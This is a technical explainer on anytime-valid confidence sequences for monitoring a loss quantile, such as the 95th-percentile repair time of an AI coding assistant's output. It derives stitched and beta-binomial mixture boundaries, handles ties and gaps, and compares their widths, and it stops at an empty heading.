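# Anytime-valid confidence sequences for loss quantiles in deployment monitoring

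## What is being monitored, and why repeated checks break ordinary intervals

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, recomputed as data arrive, that with a stated probability all contain an unknown quantity. Statisticians use them when observations come in a stream and nobody has fixed in advance when to look or when to stop. Monitoring a machine-learning system after its release is one example. Somebody scores how badly each task went, and the operator wants to know at any moment whether bad cases are still rare enough.

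In an invented example, a company runs an AI coding assistant, and after every task a developer logs how many minutes of human repair work the assistant's code needed. That number is the loss, L_t, which measures how badly the system did on observation t. The company has promised customers that the 95th percentile of repair time will stay at or below 30 minutes.

In general terms, the p-quantile of the loss is the smallest value that at least a share p of losses do not exceed. Here the quantile level p is 0.95. The limit, q0, is the value that the p-quantile must not exceed, and the operator fixes it before monitoring begins. An exceedance is an observation whose loss is above the limit, so a task with 31 minutes of repair counts as one and a task with exactly 30 does not. These definitions fit together in a convenient way:

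the p-quantile is at most q0 exactly when P(L > q0) ≤ 1 − p.

The 95% quantile is the smallest value that at least 95% of losses do not exceed, so it is at most 30 minutes exactly when at least 95% of tasks need 30 minutes or less. The company's promise about the percentile is therefore a promise that at most one task in twenty is an exceedance, meaning that it takes more than 30 minutes.

### Why a quantile, and what it leaves out

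Teams monitor the mean more often than quantiles, but the mean can look fine while customers suffer. If 90 tasks in 100 need two minutes of repair and the other ten need an hour, the mean is 7.8 minutes and the 95th percentile is 60 minutes.

Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, compared the two criteria on a simulated wireless base station, where the loss was the delay of a data packet. They chose one scheduler configuration by requiring a mean delay of at most 10 milliseconds and another by requiring a 90th percentile of at most 10 milliseconds. The configuration chosen on the mean met its target, but its 90th percentile was above 10 milliseconds. The one chosen on the percentile kept its 90th percentile below the limit and also happened to have a lower mean. The comparison used a single calibration dataset, so it illustrates the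 difference but doesn't measure how often it matters.

Another, more technical reason to monitor a quantile instead of the mean is that a bound on a quantile requires no assumption about the tail of the loss. It depends only on how many losses fall on each side of a value. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) monitors a mean loss and has to assume that the loss is bounded. Without that or some other assumption about the tail, the data cannot show how far the observed mean is from the true one. Repair time has no natural upper limit. If one task in ten thousand took a month, a sample of a few hundred tasks would probably not include it.

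The same property makes a quantile insensitive to the size of the losses beyond it. Suppose 96 tasks in 100 need five minutes of repair and four need 45. The 95th percentile is five minutes. If those four tasks instead need ten hours each, the 95th percentile is still five minutes and the exceedance rate is still 4%. The mean rises from 6.6 minutes to 28.8, which would still pass a limit of 30. An operator who worries about catastrophic tasks has to monitor something else as well. The 99th percentile would work in this case, since it rises from 45 minutes to 600, but exceedances of a limit on it should be five times rarer, so evidence about them accumulates more slowly. The 99th percentile also doesn't reflect how bad the worst 1% of tasks are.

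### The certificate before release

Before the assistant goes live, the company can test it on a sample of tasks and certify once that it meets the limit. Farzaneh and Simeone describe how to do this when choosing among candidate configurations of a system. For each candidate, they test the hypothesis that the quantile is above the limit, and they accept the candidate only if the data provide strong enough evidence against that hypothesis. Their upper confidence bound on the quantile is an order statistic (the k-th smallest loss in the sample) somewhat above the sample quantile. The p-value is the smallest error level at which this bound is no higher than the limit, and they correct it for the number of candidates.

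Suppose the company tests one candidate on 200 tasks. If the true 95th percentile were above 30 minutes, each task would have a more than 5% chance of being an exceedance. The chance of seeing four or fewer exceedances would then be less than 2.7%, while the chance of seeing five or fewer could be about 6%. At an error level of 5%, the company may therefore certify the assistant if it sees at most four exceedances, far fewer than the ten that would make up exactly 5% of the sample.

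The certificate covers the conditions under which the company collected those 200 tasks. Developers will bring the assistant new programming languages and bigger codebases, and the certificate will then describe a distribution the assistant no longer faces. In a medical example from Podkopaev and Ramdas, the prevalence of a disease changes in flu season, and its symptoms can also change through mutations or partly effective vaccines. They also point out that many such changes do no harm. When they fed corrupted images to a network trained on clean handwritten digits, some corruptions hurt its accuracy and others were benign. An alarm on every change in the inputs would go off for both. This is a good reason to monitor the loss itself, at least where somebody can observe it.

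### Looking again

The 95% coverage of the usual confidence interval applies to a single check at a sample size chosen beforehand. It no longer holds if an operator monitors the loss after release by recomputing the interval after every task and acting the first time it lies wholly on one side of the limit. Each further check is another chance for the interval to miss the true value.

The effect is large even with few looks. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes a calculation for clinical trials in which ten unadjusted looks at the accumulating data raise a nominal 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20%. The rate would reach 40% with ten unrelated datasets, but it rises less in a trial because the looks share most of their data. To bring the overall rate back to 5%, McPherson had to test at 1.07% each time.

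An operator who checks after every task makes far more than ten checks. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with a coin that comes up heads 60% of the time. They computed the textbook lower bound on the probability of heads, set to fail 10% of the time, and recomputed it as the flips came in, up to 1,000 flips. Over 1,000 repetitions, the share in which the bound had been wrong at least once quickly passed 10%, although the same bound's error rate stayed within 10% when they checked it only once, at a fixed sample size. A bound built for continuous monitoring kept its error rate within 10% in both cases.

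How bad does it get if the operator never stops looking? For quantiles there is an exact answer. The ordinary 95% interval takes as its ends the sample quantiles at levels p ± 1.96·√(p(1−p)/t), where t is the number of observations. Howard and Ramdas (2021), in *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing*, prove that an upper end fails at some time with probability one if its margin eventually stays below a fixed fraction of

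√(2p(1−p)·log log t / t),

at least when the loss distribution has no jump at the quantile. The ordinary margin does, because log log t grows without limit and 1.96 does not grow at all. The growth is extremely slow, though. The two margins are about equal at a thousand observations, and at a million the ratio is still only 1.17. So the theorem makes failure certain in the end and is silent on when, and the simulations are the better guide to the first few months of a deployment.

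*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces complaints about repeated checking to the 1940s, when William Feller noticed the problem in studies of extra-sensory perception. It also cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. Researchers can be told not to check early, but the operator of a live system has to check results as they arrive.

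One repair is to keep the textbook interval but divide the error budget among the looks. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried this with a look after every 25 observations. If each look's share is half the previous one, the intervals stop narrowing because the k-th look needs a multiplier that grows like √k, which cancels the gain from having k times as much data. Shares proportional to 1/k² let the intervals narrow, but at every sample size Podkopaev and Ramdas considered, these intervals were still wider than a purpose-built confidence sequence. They also cover only the scheduled looks.

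### For each time, and for all times at once

Write CI_t for the interval after t observations, q for the true quantile and α for the error level, the permitted probability that the guarantee ever fails over the whole monitoring period. An ordinary interval satisfies

for each t: P(q ∈ CI_t) ≥ 1 − α.

A confidence sequence satisfies

P(for all t ≥ 1: q ∈ CI_t) ≥ 1 − α.

The notation for the two guarantees differs only in where "for all t" appears. Suppose a thousand companies each run the same assistant. With ordinary 95% intervals, about 50 of them have an interval that misses the true value at any given moment, but the set of companies changes over time, so the number whose interval has missed at least once keeps growing. With 95% confidence sequences, we should expect no more than about 50 of the thousand to ever have an interval that misses.

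Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, use this definition and show that it is equivalent to correct coverage at every stopping time, meaning every rule that decides from the data so far whether to stop. Ramdas (2018), in *Confidence sequences*, gives a short proof. If every interval contains q, then so does the one at which the operator stops. The converse uses the rule "stop at the first interval that misses q". No real operator could follow this rule, since it requires knowing q, but it is a valid stopping time. If coverage holds even under that rule, then the probability of any miss is at most α. An operator who wants to be free to stop by any rule therefore needs a confidence sequence. The guarantee also covers an operator who later goes back and picks an earlier moment to report. Methods with this property are called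 anytime-valid.

Confidence sequences are wider than ordinary intervals. For means, Howard and colleagues have a confidence sequence that stays within a factor of two of the ordinary interval's width over five orders of magnitude in sample size. That seems a modest increase for an unlimited number of looks, but it means an operator has to wait longer. Widths shrink roughly with the square root of the sample size, so an interval twice as wide needs about four times the data to reach the same precision.

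### Alarm and assurance

To raise an alarm, an operator needs a lower confidence bound above 30 minutes, as evidence that the 95th percentile has exceeded 30. To assure a customer that the assistant is still within its limit, the operator needs an upper confidence bound at or below 30. While the interval contains values on both sides of 30, neither claim is justified.

Early in a deployment, the absence of an alarm does not show that the system is within its limit. An alarm can come quickly, because a few early exceedances are strong evidence that the limit is broken. If the limit holds and tasks are independent, the probability that the first three tasks are all exceedances is at most one in 8,000. Assurance takes longer, even when every task goes well. If the exceedance rate were just above 5%, 58 tasks without an exceedance would still occur 5.1% of the time. Even a single check at a sample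 size fixed in advance therefore needs 59 tasks without an exceedance for assurance at the 5% level, and a confidence sequence needs more.

Podkopaev and Ramdas's procedure raises an alarm when a lower bound on the mean loss passes a threshold, which may be fixed or estimated from a sample collected before deployment. The certificate before release was instead an assurance, which required evidence that the system is safe. An operator who wants both an alarm and an assurance during deployment can run a one-sided confidence sequence for each. As long as the true quantile does not change, the operator can make only one kind of mistake, a false alarm if the quantile is within the limit or a false assurance if it is not. Each sequence can therefore use the whole error level α. However, the interval formed from both bounds has a weaker coverage guarantee of 1 − 2α.

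### Where the idea came from

Howard and Ramdas credit the idea of a confidence sequence to Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins, who published "Confidence Sequences for Mean, Variance, and Median" in 1967. However, Paulson (1969) wrote in *Sequential Interval Estimation for the Means of Normal Populations* that Abraham Wald seemed to have introduced such sequences earlier, in his book on sequential analysis, and that Darling and Robbins had added new types. The subject remained niche until around 2017, according to Ramdas and colleagues.

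Confidence sequences have covered a quantile from the start, which matters for monitoring. Darling and Robbins built one for the median by turning a question about the size of observations into one about the proportion that fall below a value. Howard and Ramdas note that the method extends easily to any other fixed quantile and that its intervals already narrow at the fastest possible rate. However, the margin is the same for every quantile. Its constants are excellent for the median, but it is needlessly wide near the 95th percentile, where the proportion of observations below the quantile varies much less from sample to sample.

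## How a quantile becomes a sequence of coin flips

Darling and Robbins's step from the size of observations to the proportion below a value also underlies the newer methods. Howard and Ramdas work through it first in the simplest setting, where the losses are independent and come from one continuous distribution with p-quantile q. Score each loss by which side of q it falls on:

ξ_t = 1 if L_t ≤ q, and ξ_t = 0 if L_t > q.

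By the definition of q, each score is 1 with probability exactly p. For the 95th percentile, the scores are therefore flips of a coin that comes up 1 with probability 0.95. This holds whether repair times cluster around five minutes or have a tail that runs into weeks. We can't observe the flips because we don't know q, but we know their distribution exactly.

The flips lie between 0 and 1 however large the losses get, so a bound on a quantile needs no assumption about the tail of the loss distribution. Because only the order of the losses matters, the general results of Howard and Ramdas also cover losses that are ranked grades rather than numbers, such as a scale from "usable as is" to "discarded".

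An operator can check whether a value x could be the p-quantile by counting the losses at or below x and testing whether that count is a plausible number of heads from a coin that lands heads with probability p. The values of x that pass form the confidence interval. If the sample size is fixed in advance, this is a standard binomial test. Continuous monitoring requires limits that the running count at the true quantile is unlikely to cross at any time.

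### Ville's inequality

Those limits come from a type of random process called a nonnegative supermartingale. It never falls below zero, and its expected next value, given everything seen so far, is at most its current value. Ramdas and colleagues interpret such a process, when it starts at 1, as the wealth of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis at odds that are fair, or worse than fair, if the hypothesis is true. Write K_t for the gambler's wealth after t observations. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, states that if the hypothesis is true,

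P(K_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

With α = 0.05, a gambler who starts with one dollar has at most a 5% chance of ever holding twenty dollars, however long she plays.

To prove it, let the gambler quit as soon as her wealth reaches 1/α, or after m rounds if it has not. Quitting early is just another way of playing the same unfavourable game, so her expected final wealth is still at most 1. If she reached the target she leaves with at least 1/α, and otherwise she leaves with at least zero. Therefore

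1 ≥ E[final wealth] ≥ (1/α) · P(she reaches 1/α within m rounds),

and the probability on the right is at most α. This holds for every m, so it also holds if she never has to leave. The proof would fail if wealth could go negative. A gambler with unlimited credit can double her stake after every loss and reach almost any target almost surely, at the risk of a huge debt.

The inequality is slightly loose when observations arrive one at a time, because wealth usually jumps past 1/α instead of landing on it. Ramdas and colleagues regard this as a minor effect. More is lost when an operator stops for good below the threshold, for example with K_t at 10 when the threshold is 20. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023), which proves Ville's inequality by the stopping argument above, shows that this operator may draw one random number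 U, uniform between 0 and 1, and reject the hypothesis if K_t ≥ U/α. At a wealth of 10, this gives even odds of rejection, and the overall error probability stays within α. However, two operators with identical data can reach opposite verdicts.

### The straight-line boundary

For the coin flips, Howard and Ramdas use the process

K_t = exp(λ·Σ(ξ_i − p) − λ²t/8), with K_0 = 1,

where the sum runs over the first t observations and λ is a number fixed before the data arrive. If λ is positive, K_t grows when there are clearly more 1s than expected, and if λ is negative it grows when there are clearly fewer.

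Each observation multiplies K_t by exp(λ(ξ_t − p) − λ²/8). The process is a supermartingale if this factor has an expected value of at most 1, which means that

E[exp(λ(ξ_t − p))] ≤ exp(λ²/8).

Wassily Hoeffding proved this in 1963 for any random variable between 0 and 1 with mean p. For a coin, the logarithm of the left side, as a function of λ, is zero and has zero slope at λ = 0. Its second derivative is always the variance of some coin flip, which is at most 1/4. Integrating twice from 0 then shows that the logarithm is at most λ²/8.

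By Ville's inequality, K_t stays below 1/α for ever with probability at least 1 − α. Taking logarithms and dividing by a positive λ gives

Σ(ξ_i − p) < log(1/α)/λ + λt/8 for all t.

The right-hand side is a straight line in t, with intercept log(1/α)/λ and slope λ/8. Replacing λ with −λ gives the mirror image, a line below zero that the sum is equally unlikely to cross.

Each line can fail with probability α, so the pair can fail with probability up to 2α. For an interval with coverage 1 − α, each line gets α/2, which changes log(1/α) to log(2/α). Howard and Ramdas omit this correction in their introductory derivation, where both lines have log(1/α) but the stated coverage is 1 − α. The proof of their main theorem gives α/2 to each line.

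With the error level divided this way, write

u_t = log(2/α)/(λt) + λ/8.

Then, with probability at least 1 − α, the number of losses at or below q lies strictly between t(p − u_t) and t(p + u_t) at all times t.

### From a count to two losses

The sum of the flips counts the losses at or below an unknown value, and bounds on the count can be turned into bounds on the value. For p = 0.95, α = 0.05 and λ = 0.17, the bounds allow the count to differ from 0.95t by less than 21.70 + 0.02125t, which is 42.95 at t = 1,000. The bounds on the number of repair times at or below the true 95th percentile are therefore 907.05 and 992.95.

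Since the count is a whole number, at most 992 of the 1,000 losses are at or below q, and the 993rd smallest must be above it. At least 908 losses are at or below q, so the 908th smallest is too. The interval for the 95th percentile thus runs from the 908th to the 993rd smallest repair time, and both are in the company's log. In general, the lower end is the order statistic whose rank is the first whole number above t(p − u_t), and the upper end has rank t(p + u_t), rounded up. (The introductory version in Howard and Ramdas takes the 907th loss as the lower end, which is valid but one rank lower than necessary.)

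To compare the interval with a limit of 30 minutes, the company only needs to count exceedances among the 1,000 tasks. If there are at most seven, the upper end of the interval is at or below 30 minutes, and the company can assure its customers that the limit holds. If there are at least 93, the lower end is above 30 minutes, which triggers an alarm. An assistant exactly at its limit would average 50 exceedances.

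If the rank of the upper end is larger than t, there is no upper bound yet. With this λ, there is none for the first 754 tasks, even if none of them is an exceedance. A single check planned in advance, with its whole 5% error on the upper side, needed 59 tasks to give an upper bound.

### Why the interval never shrinks to a point

The value 0.17 was chosen to minimize the margin at 1,000 tasks. A larger λ lowers the intercept of the line but makes it steeper, and the margin at a given t is smallest when λ = √(8·log(2/α)/t), which is 0.172 at t = 1,000. The margin u_t is then √(log(2/α)/(2t)), the same as Hoeffding's inequality gives for a single check at that sample size. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales*, show that for each of a family of classical bounds, there is a line that matches the one-time bound at a chosen sample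 size and also holds at all other times, with the same error probability. An operator therefore gets an interval as narrow as Hoeffding's at the chosen sample size, but wider than Hoeffding's at any other.

| Tasks | Ranks of the two ends | Margin with λ = 0.17, in percentage points | Hoeffding margin for one planned check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 908 and 993 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| 10,000 | 9,266 and 9,735 | 2.34 | 1.36 |
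| 100,000 | 92,854 and 97,147 | 2.15 | 0.43 |

As the sample grows, the first term of u_t goes to zero and λ/8 remains, so the ends of the interval converge to the 92.9th and 97.1st percentiles of the loss. These are different values when the distribution is continuous.

This can determine whether monitoring is useful. Suppose repair times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of nine minutes. The true 95th percentile is 27 minutes, so the company is keeping its promise, but the interval settles at about 23.8 to 31.9 minutes. Because its upper end stays above 30, the company will almost certainly never be able to give the assurance, even after a million tasks.

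The limit on precision comes from the size of the gambler's stake, λ. Suppose she bets against a wrong candidate x, and the true share of losses at or below x is p + δ. Her log wealth then changes by λδ − λ²/8 per observation on average. If δ is between 0 and λ/8, she loses money in the long run even though x is not the quantile. Her stake is too large for so small an error, and collecting more data does not help. A smaller λ reduces the range of errors she misses but raises the intercept, so the operator has to wait longer for a first upper bound. Removing the limit requires a curved boundary, like those of the confidence sequences in the next section.

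The other source of width is the term λ²/8, which allows every flip a variance of 1/4, as if the coin were fair. A coin with bias 0.95 has a variance of only 0.0475. Howard and colleagues replace λ²/8 with the exact value for the coin,

log(p·e^((1−p)λ) + (1−p)·e^(−pλ)),

which at λ = 0.17 is 0.00065 instead of 0.0036. The boundary is still a straight line, but much lower. If the operator again tunes it for 1,000 tasks, now with λ = 0.45 for the upper end and −0.35 for the lower, the interval runs from the 931st to the 968th smallest loss. Assurance then allows up to 32 exceedances instead of seven, and an alarm takes 70 instead of 93. With no exceedances at all, the first assurance comes after 202 tasks instead of 755.

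With the exact term, K_t is also a likelihood ratio, the probability of the observed flips under one coin divided by their probability under another. At λ = 0.45 it compares an exceedance rate of about 3.25% with one of 5%, and at λ = −0.35 it compares about 6.95% with 5%. The operator therefore chooses λ according to which departure from 5% they most want to detect. Howard and colleagues identify the procedure as a version of Wald's sequential probability ratio test that stops only when the ratio gets large. The interval still does not shrink to a point, because its ends settle near the 94.1st and 95.9th percentiles. In the exponential example the upper end would settle at 28.8 minutes, low enough for the assurance.

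### Ties, zeros and gaps

Repair times in real logs are not continuous, because developers round to the nearest five minutes and many tasks need no repair. Suppose 93% of tasks take less than 30 minutes, 4% are logged as exactly 30, and 3% take longer. The 95th percentile is then 30 minutes, but a coin that lands heads when the loss is at or below 30 has bias 0.97 instead of 0.95, and counting only losses strictly below 30 as heads lowers the bias to 0.93.

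Howard and Ramdas solve this by giving ties partial credit. A loss below q still scores 1 and a loss above q still scores 0, but a loss equal to q scores

π = (p − P(L < q)) / P(L = q).

In the example, π is 0.02/0.04 = 0.5, and the average score is 0.93 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.95, as required. The scores are no longer coin flips, but they still lie between 0 and 1 and have mean p, which is all Hoeffding's inequality requires. The exact term for the coin also remains valid as an upper bound, so both straight lines still hold.

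The operator knows neither q nor π, but does not need them, because the total score always lies between two counts:

number of losses < q ≤ total score ≤ number of losses ≤ q.

With λ = 0.17 and 1,000 tasks, the upper line implies that at most 992 losses are strictly below q, so the 993rd smallest is at least q. The lower line implies that at least 908 are at or below q, so the 908th smallest is at most q. These are the same two order statistics as before, except that q may now equal one of them.

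Ties can even narrow the interval. If 60% of tasks need no repair, the median repair time is zero. For the median, the same λ gives an interval from the 458th to the 543rd smallest of 1,000 losses. About 600 of those losses are zero, so both endpoints are zero and the interval is a single point, the true median, even though the boundary is still a straight line.

A gap in the distribution can also make the quantile ambiguous. Suppose exactly 95% of tasks need 12 minutes or less and all the others need 45 minutes or more, with some at 45. Any value from 12 up to 45 then separates the lower 95% from the rest. Howard and Ramdas distinguish the lower quantile, which is the p-quantile as defined earlier and here is 12 minutes, from the upper quantile, which is the point where the share of losses at or below it first rises above 95%, here 45 minutes. With probability at least 1 − α, the confidence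 sequence's lower end is at or below 12 and its upper end is at or above 45 at all times. The company's promise concerns the lower quantile, so the assistant meets its limit, but the company can't expect to be able to give the assurance. The assistant's exceedance rate is exactly 5%, and the slightest increase would move the 95th percentile from 12 minutes to 45.

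## Confidence sequences for one quantile and for all quantiles

The interval for the 95th percentile stops narrowing under a straight-line boundary because no single stake λ works well for both large and small errors. The main theorem of Howard and Ramdas gives two curved boundaries that let the interval keep narrowing. The stitched boundary uses a new straight line for each stretch of the deployment, and the beta-binomial mixture boundary spreads the gambler's capital over many stakes from the start. Either boundary limits how many losses can fall at or below the true quantile, and the ends of the interval are again order statistics. The theorem assumes independent losses from a single distribution.

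### Stitching

A line tuned for 1,000 tasks is nearly as good at 700 or 1,400, so an operator can cover all sample sizes with a series of lines, each tuned for its own epoch. Howard and Ramdas use epochs that grow geometrically, each ending at 2.04 times the number of tasks at which the previous one ended. The tenth epoch runs from about 612 to 1,248 tasks.

Each line can fail, so the lines must share the error level. There are infinitely many lines, so the shares must shrink. The k-th epoch gets a share proportional to 1/k^1.4, which gives the first epoch 32% of the error level and the tenth 1.3%. Small shares raise the intercept of a line only modestly, because the intercept depends on the logarithm of the share. The number of epochs grows like log t, so the effect of the shrinking shares grows only like log log t.

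A single formula lies above all the lines:

f_t(p) = 1.5·√(p(1−p)·ℓ(t)) + 0.8·ℓ(t), where ℓ(t) = (1.4·log log(2.1t) + log(10/α)) / t.

With probability at least 1 − α, the p-quantile lies between the sample quantiles at levels p − f_t(p) and p + f_t(p) at all times t.

For p = 0.95 and α = 0.05, ℓ(1,000) is 0.00815 and the margin is 0.0295 + 0.0065 = 0.036. The interval at 1,000 tasks therefore runs from the sample quantile at level 0.914 to the one at level 0.986, which are the 914th and 987th smallest repair times. The interval has no upper bound while p + f_t(p) exceeds 1, which is the case until task 573.

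The term 0.8·ℓ(t) corrects for the coin's skewness. At p = 0.95, a score can fall 0.95 below its mean but rise only 0.05 above it, so only the lower end of the interval needs the correction. In the general formula, the upper end's term has a factor of (1 − 2p)/3, which is negative here, and the simplified formula replaces it with a worst case over all p. When p is at least one half, an operator can safely drop the term from the upper end, because a positive stake λ tilts the coin further from fair and its variance therefore never exceeds p(1−p). Dropping the term lowers the upper end at 1,000 tasks from the 987th to the 980th smallest loss, and the first upper bound then comes at task 340.

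### A mixture of bets

The other construction starts from the likelihood ratio that compares two coins. Suppose the gambler divides her first dollar among many accounts, one for each possible bias x of the coin. The account for x bets that the bias is x instead of p, and after t flips its value has been multiplied by

x^N·(1−x)^(t−N) / (p^N·(1−p)^(t−N)),

where N is the number of losses at or below the true quantile. If the bias really is p, no account can grow in expectation, and neither can their total. Statisticians call this the method of mixtures.

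Howard and Ramdas distribute the dollar according to a beta distribution with parameters a = r/(1−p) and b = r/p, whose mean is p. The total then has an explicit form,

K_t = B(a + N, b + t − N) / (B(a, b)·p^N·(1−p)^(t−N)),

where B(a, b) is the beta function, the integral of u^(a−1)·(1−u)^(b−1) from 0 to 1. A numerical search finds the smallest and largest N for which K_t is below 1/α, the threshold in Ville's inequality, and these counts give the two ends of the interval.

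The number r determines how the gambler spreads her capital. She starts as if she had already seen r/(p(1−p)) flips, a share p of them heads, so a larger r concentrates her bets on small departures from p. To make the interval tightest around a chosen sample size m, Howard and Ramdas recommend

r/(p(1−p)) = m / (−W(−α²/e) − 1) − 1.

Here W is the lower branch of the Lambert W function, so z = W(y) is the more negative real solution of z·e^z = y. For α = 0.05 the denominator is 8.21. With m = 1,000 and p = 0.95, the rule gives r = 5.74, equivalent to 121 earlier flips. The beta distribution then has a standard deviation of two percentage points, so the gambler puts most of her money on exceedance rates between 3% and 7%.

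With this tuning, the interval at 1,000 tasks runs from the 928th to the 970th smallest loss, and the first upper bound can come at task 160. With m = 200, the first upper bound could have come by task 97, and the interval at 1,000 tasks would still run from the 927th to the 970th loss. Choosing a small m therefore widens the later interval only slightly. Howard and Ramdas's plots show the same asymmetry, with the margin deteriorating quickly at sample sizes below about m/2 and slowly above m. They advise setting m near the smallest sample size at which the operator wants to draw conclusions.

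### What the freedom to look costs

The table compares both methods with an ordinary normal interval for one planned check. All entries are for the 95th percentile at α = 0.05.

| Tasks | Stitching, simple formula | Mixture with m = 1,000 | One planned normal interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 914 and 987 | 928 and 970 | 937 and 964 |
| 10,000 | 9,398 and 9,603 | 9,428 and 9,569 | 9,458 and 9,543 |
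| 100,000 | 94,687 and 95,314 | 94,752 and 95,244 | 94,865 and 95,136 |

At 1,000 tasks, the company can assure its customers with at most 36 exceedances under the planned interval, 30 under the mixture and 13 under stitching. An alarm requires at least 64, 73 and 87 exceedances respectively. Measured in ranks, the mixture is 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as the planned interval throughout the table.

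The curved boundaries also give the assurance for the assistant with exponential repair times, which has an exceedance rate of 3.57% and would almost certainly never get it from the simplest straight line. If exceedances arrive at their average rate, the mixture gives the assurance after about 1,900 tasks and the simple stitching formula after about 5,300. The sharper straight line, with the exact term for the coin and λ = 0.45, would be slightly faster, at about 1,650 tasks, because it is tuned to an exceedance rate of 3.25%, which is close to the true rate. But if the true rate were 4.5%, this line would almost certainly never give the assurance, while the mixture would need about 20,000 tasks.

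Since all the intervals are simultaneously correct with probability 1 − α, an operator can also keep the highest lower end and the lowest upper end seen so far. Howard and Ramdas point out that if the losses do not come from one distribution, this combined interval can become empty, which at least reveals the problem, or misleadingly short, which is harder to notice.

Some operators may not need this guarantee. Howard and Ramdas also prove that if an ordinary interval's coverage at each single time is asymptotically at least 1 − α, then the expected share of times at which it misses the true value is asymptotically at most α. That may be enough for a dashboard that people only read. It isn't enough for an operator who acts the first time the interval crosses the limit, because a single miss can trigger a wrong action.

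### Why the slower rate usually wins

No confidence sequence can narrow faster than the law of the iterated logarithm permits. This is the same bound, √(2p(1−p)·log log t / t), that defeats the ordinary interval in the end. The stitched margin shrinks at this rate, with 3.15 in place of 2 under the root, which makes it about 25% wider than the bound in the limit. The mixture's margin is approximately

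√(p(1−p)·log(p(1−p)·t / (C²α²)) / t),

where C depends on p and r. It has log t where the bound has log log t, so in the long run stitching must be narrower.

With the tunings in the table, the stitched interval becomes narrower than the mixture's only at roughly 650 million tasks. One reason is that the simple stitched formula is tuned to be valid and useful from the first task on, and it has used up most of its error level by task 1,000. If the epochs start at 1,000 instead, the stitched interval at task 1,000 runs from the 927th to the 972nd loss, which is hardly wider than the mixture's. It still doesn't become narrower than the mixture's until around 14 million tasks.

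The underlying reason is that every boundary has to divide the same total error level over an infinite range of sample sizes. With the mixture, the chance of a first crossing falls geometrically from one epoch to the next, so nearly all of the error level goes to sample sizes around m. A boundary that attains the optimal rate has to reserve a substantial part for sample sizes that the company will never reach, which makes its intervals wider now.

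The same trade-off appears within stitching. Howard and Ramdas show that its leading constant can come arbitrarily close to the optimal 2 if the epochs grow more slowly and the shares shrink more slowly. With a growth factor of 1.1 and shares proportional to 1/k^1.1, the leading constant drops to 2.2, but the constant term in ℓ(t) rises so much that the main part of the margin at 1,000 tasks is about 13% wider than with the standard choices.

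Howard and Ramdas compared the methods for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, all tuned to start at 32 observations. The mixture was the narrowest over the plotted range, but only slightly narrower than stitching. They also ran simulations that used the mixture and stitching to find a source with a nearly optimal quantile among ten data sources, from as few observations as possible. Over 64 runs per setting, the stitched version stayed within a factor of three of the mixture's sample size and usually within a factor of 1.5. Howard and colleagues recommend stitching only where a simple closed formula is essential. A monitoring program can easily search for two whole numbers after every task, so the mixture is the better default here. Howard and Ramdas have published implementations of all their confidence sequences in the `confseq` repository on GitHub, and the code for their plots and simulations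 in `quantilecs`.

### The variance of a rare event

Both curved boundaries depend on the quantile level through p(1−p), the variance of one coin flip, which falls from 0.0475 at the 95th percentile to 0.0099 at the 99th. Methods that allow for a variance of 1/4 at every level, as the simplest straight line does, are called sub-Gaussian because they treat the sum of the scores as having tails no heavier than those of a normal variable with that variance.

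The sub-Gaussian version of the mixture has the margin

√((t/4 + r)·log((t/4 + r) / (α²r))) / t,

with its own tuning number r. (Howard and Ramdas print it with t in place of t/4, which is valid but about twice as wide as necessary.) Tuned for 1,000 tasks, it gives a margin of 0.048 there. The interval for the 95th percentile then runs from the 903rd to the 998th smallest loss, so the company could give its assurance only with two exceedances or fewer, compared with 30 under the beta-binomial mixture.

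A margin that ignores the true variance is too wide by a factor of about √(0.25/0.0475) = 2.3 at the 95th percentile and 5.0 at the 99th. Reaching the same precision therefore requires about five times as many tasks at the 95th percentile and 25 times as many at the 99th.

The difference also affects the wait for a first upper bound, which requires the margin to fall to 1 − p. That threshold is five times smaller for the 99th percentile than for the 95th. With a sub-Gaussian margin tuned as well as possible for each percentile, the wait grows from about 920 tasks at the 95th percentile to about 23,000 at the 99th. With the stitching formula, it grows from 573 to 3,045, roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − p). The original Darling and Robbins sequence, in the form Howard and Ramdas use for comparison, gives no upper bound for the 95th percentile before task 1,554.

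### Bands over all levels

So far the operator has had to choose the quantile level before seeing the data. An analyst may instead want to look at the whole distribution of repair times and then ask about whichever percentile seems unusual. This requires a confidence band, which is a set of intervals that hold simultaneously for all quantile levels.

F(x) is the true probability that a loss is at most x, and F̂_t(x) is the share of the first t losses that are at most x. The classical band for a sample size t fixed in advance comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With probability at least 1 − α, the largest gap between F̂_t and F over all x is at most √(log(2/α)/(2t)). At 1,000 tasks and α = 0.05, this is 0.043, exactly the margin that Hoeffding's inequality gives for a single level, so the band covers all levels at once without being wider than Hoeffding's interval for one.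 However, the band has the same width everywhere and doesn't narrow in the tails, where the variance is small.

Howard and Ramdas extend the inequality to all times at once. For α below 0.25, with probability at least 1 − α, the largest gap is at most

g_t = 0.85·√((log log(et) + 0.8·log(1612/α)) / t) for all t ≥ 1.

The proof again divides time into epochs, but each epoch is only 1% longer than the one before. An inequality due to Barry James bounds the probability that a large gap occurs at any time in an epoch by twice the probability of a slightly smaller gap at the end of the epoch. The classical inequality bounds this second probability, and summing the bounds over all epochs produces the large constant 1612.

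At 1,000 tasks, g_t is 0.087, about twice the classical value. The lower bound for the 95th percentile is then the 864th smallest loss, and there is no upper bound until g_t falls to 0.05, which takes about 3,000 tasks. This band is mainly useful for levels in the middle of the distribution and, as Howard and Ramdas say of their own work, for proofs.

#### Double stitching

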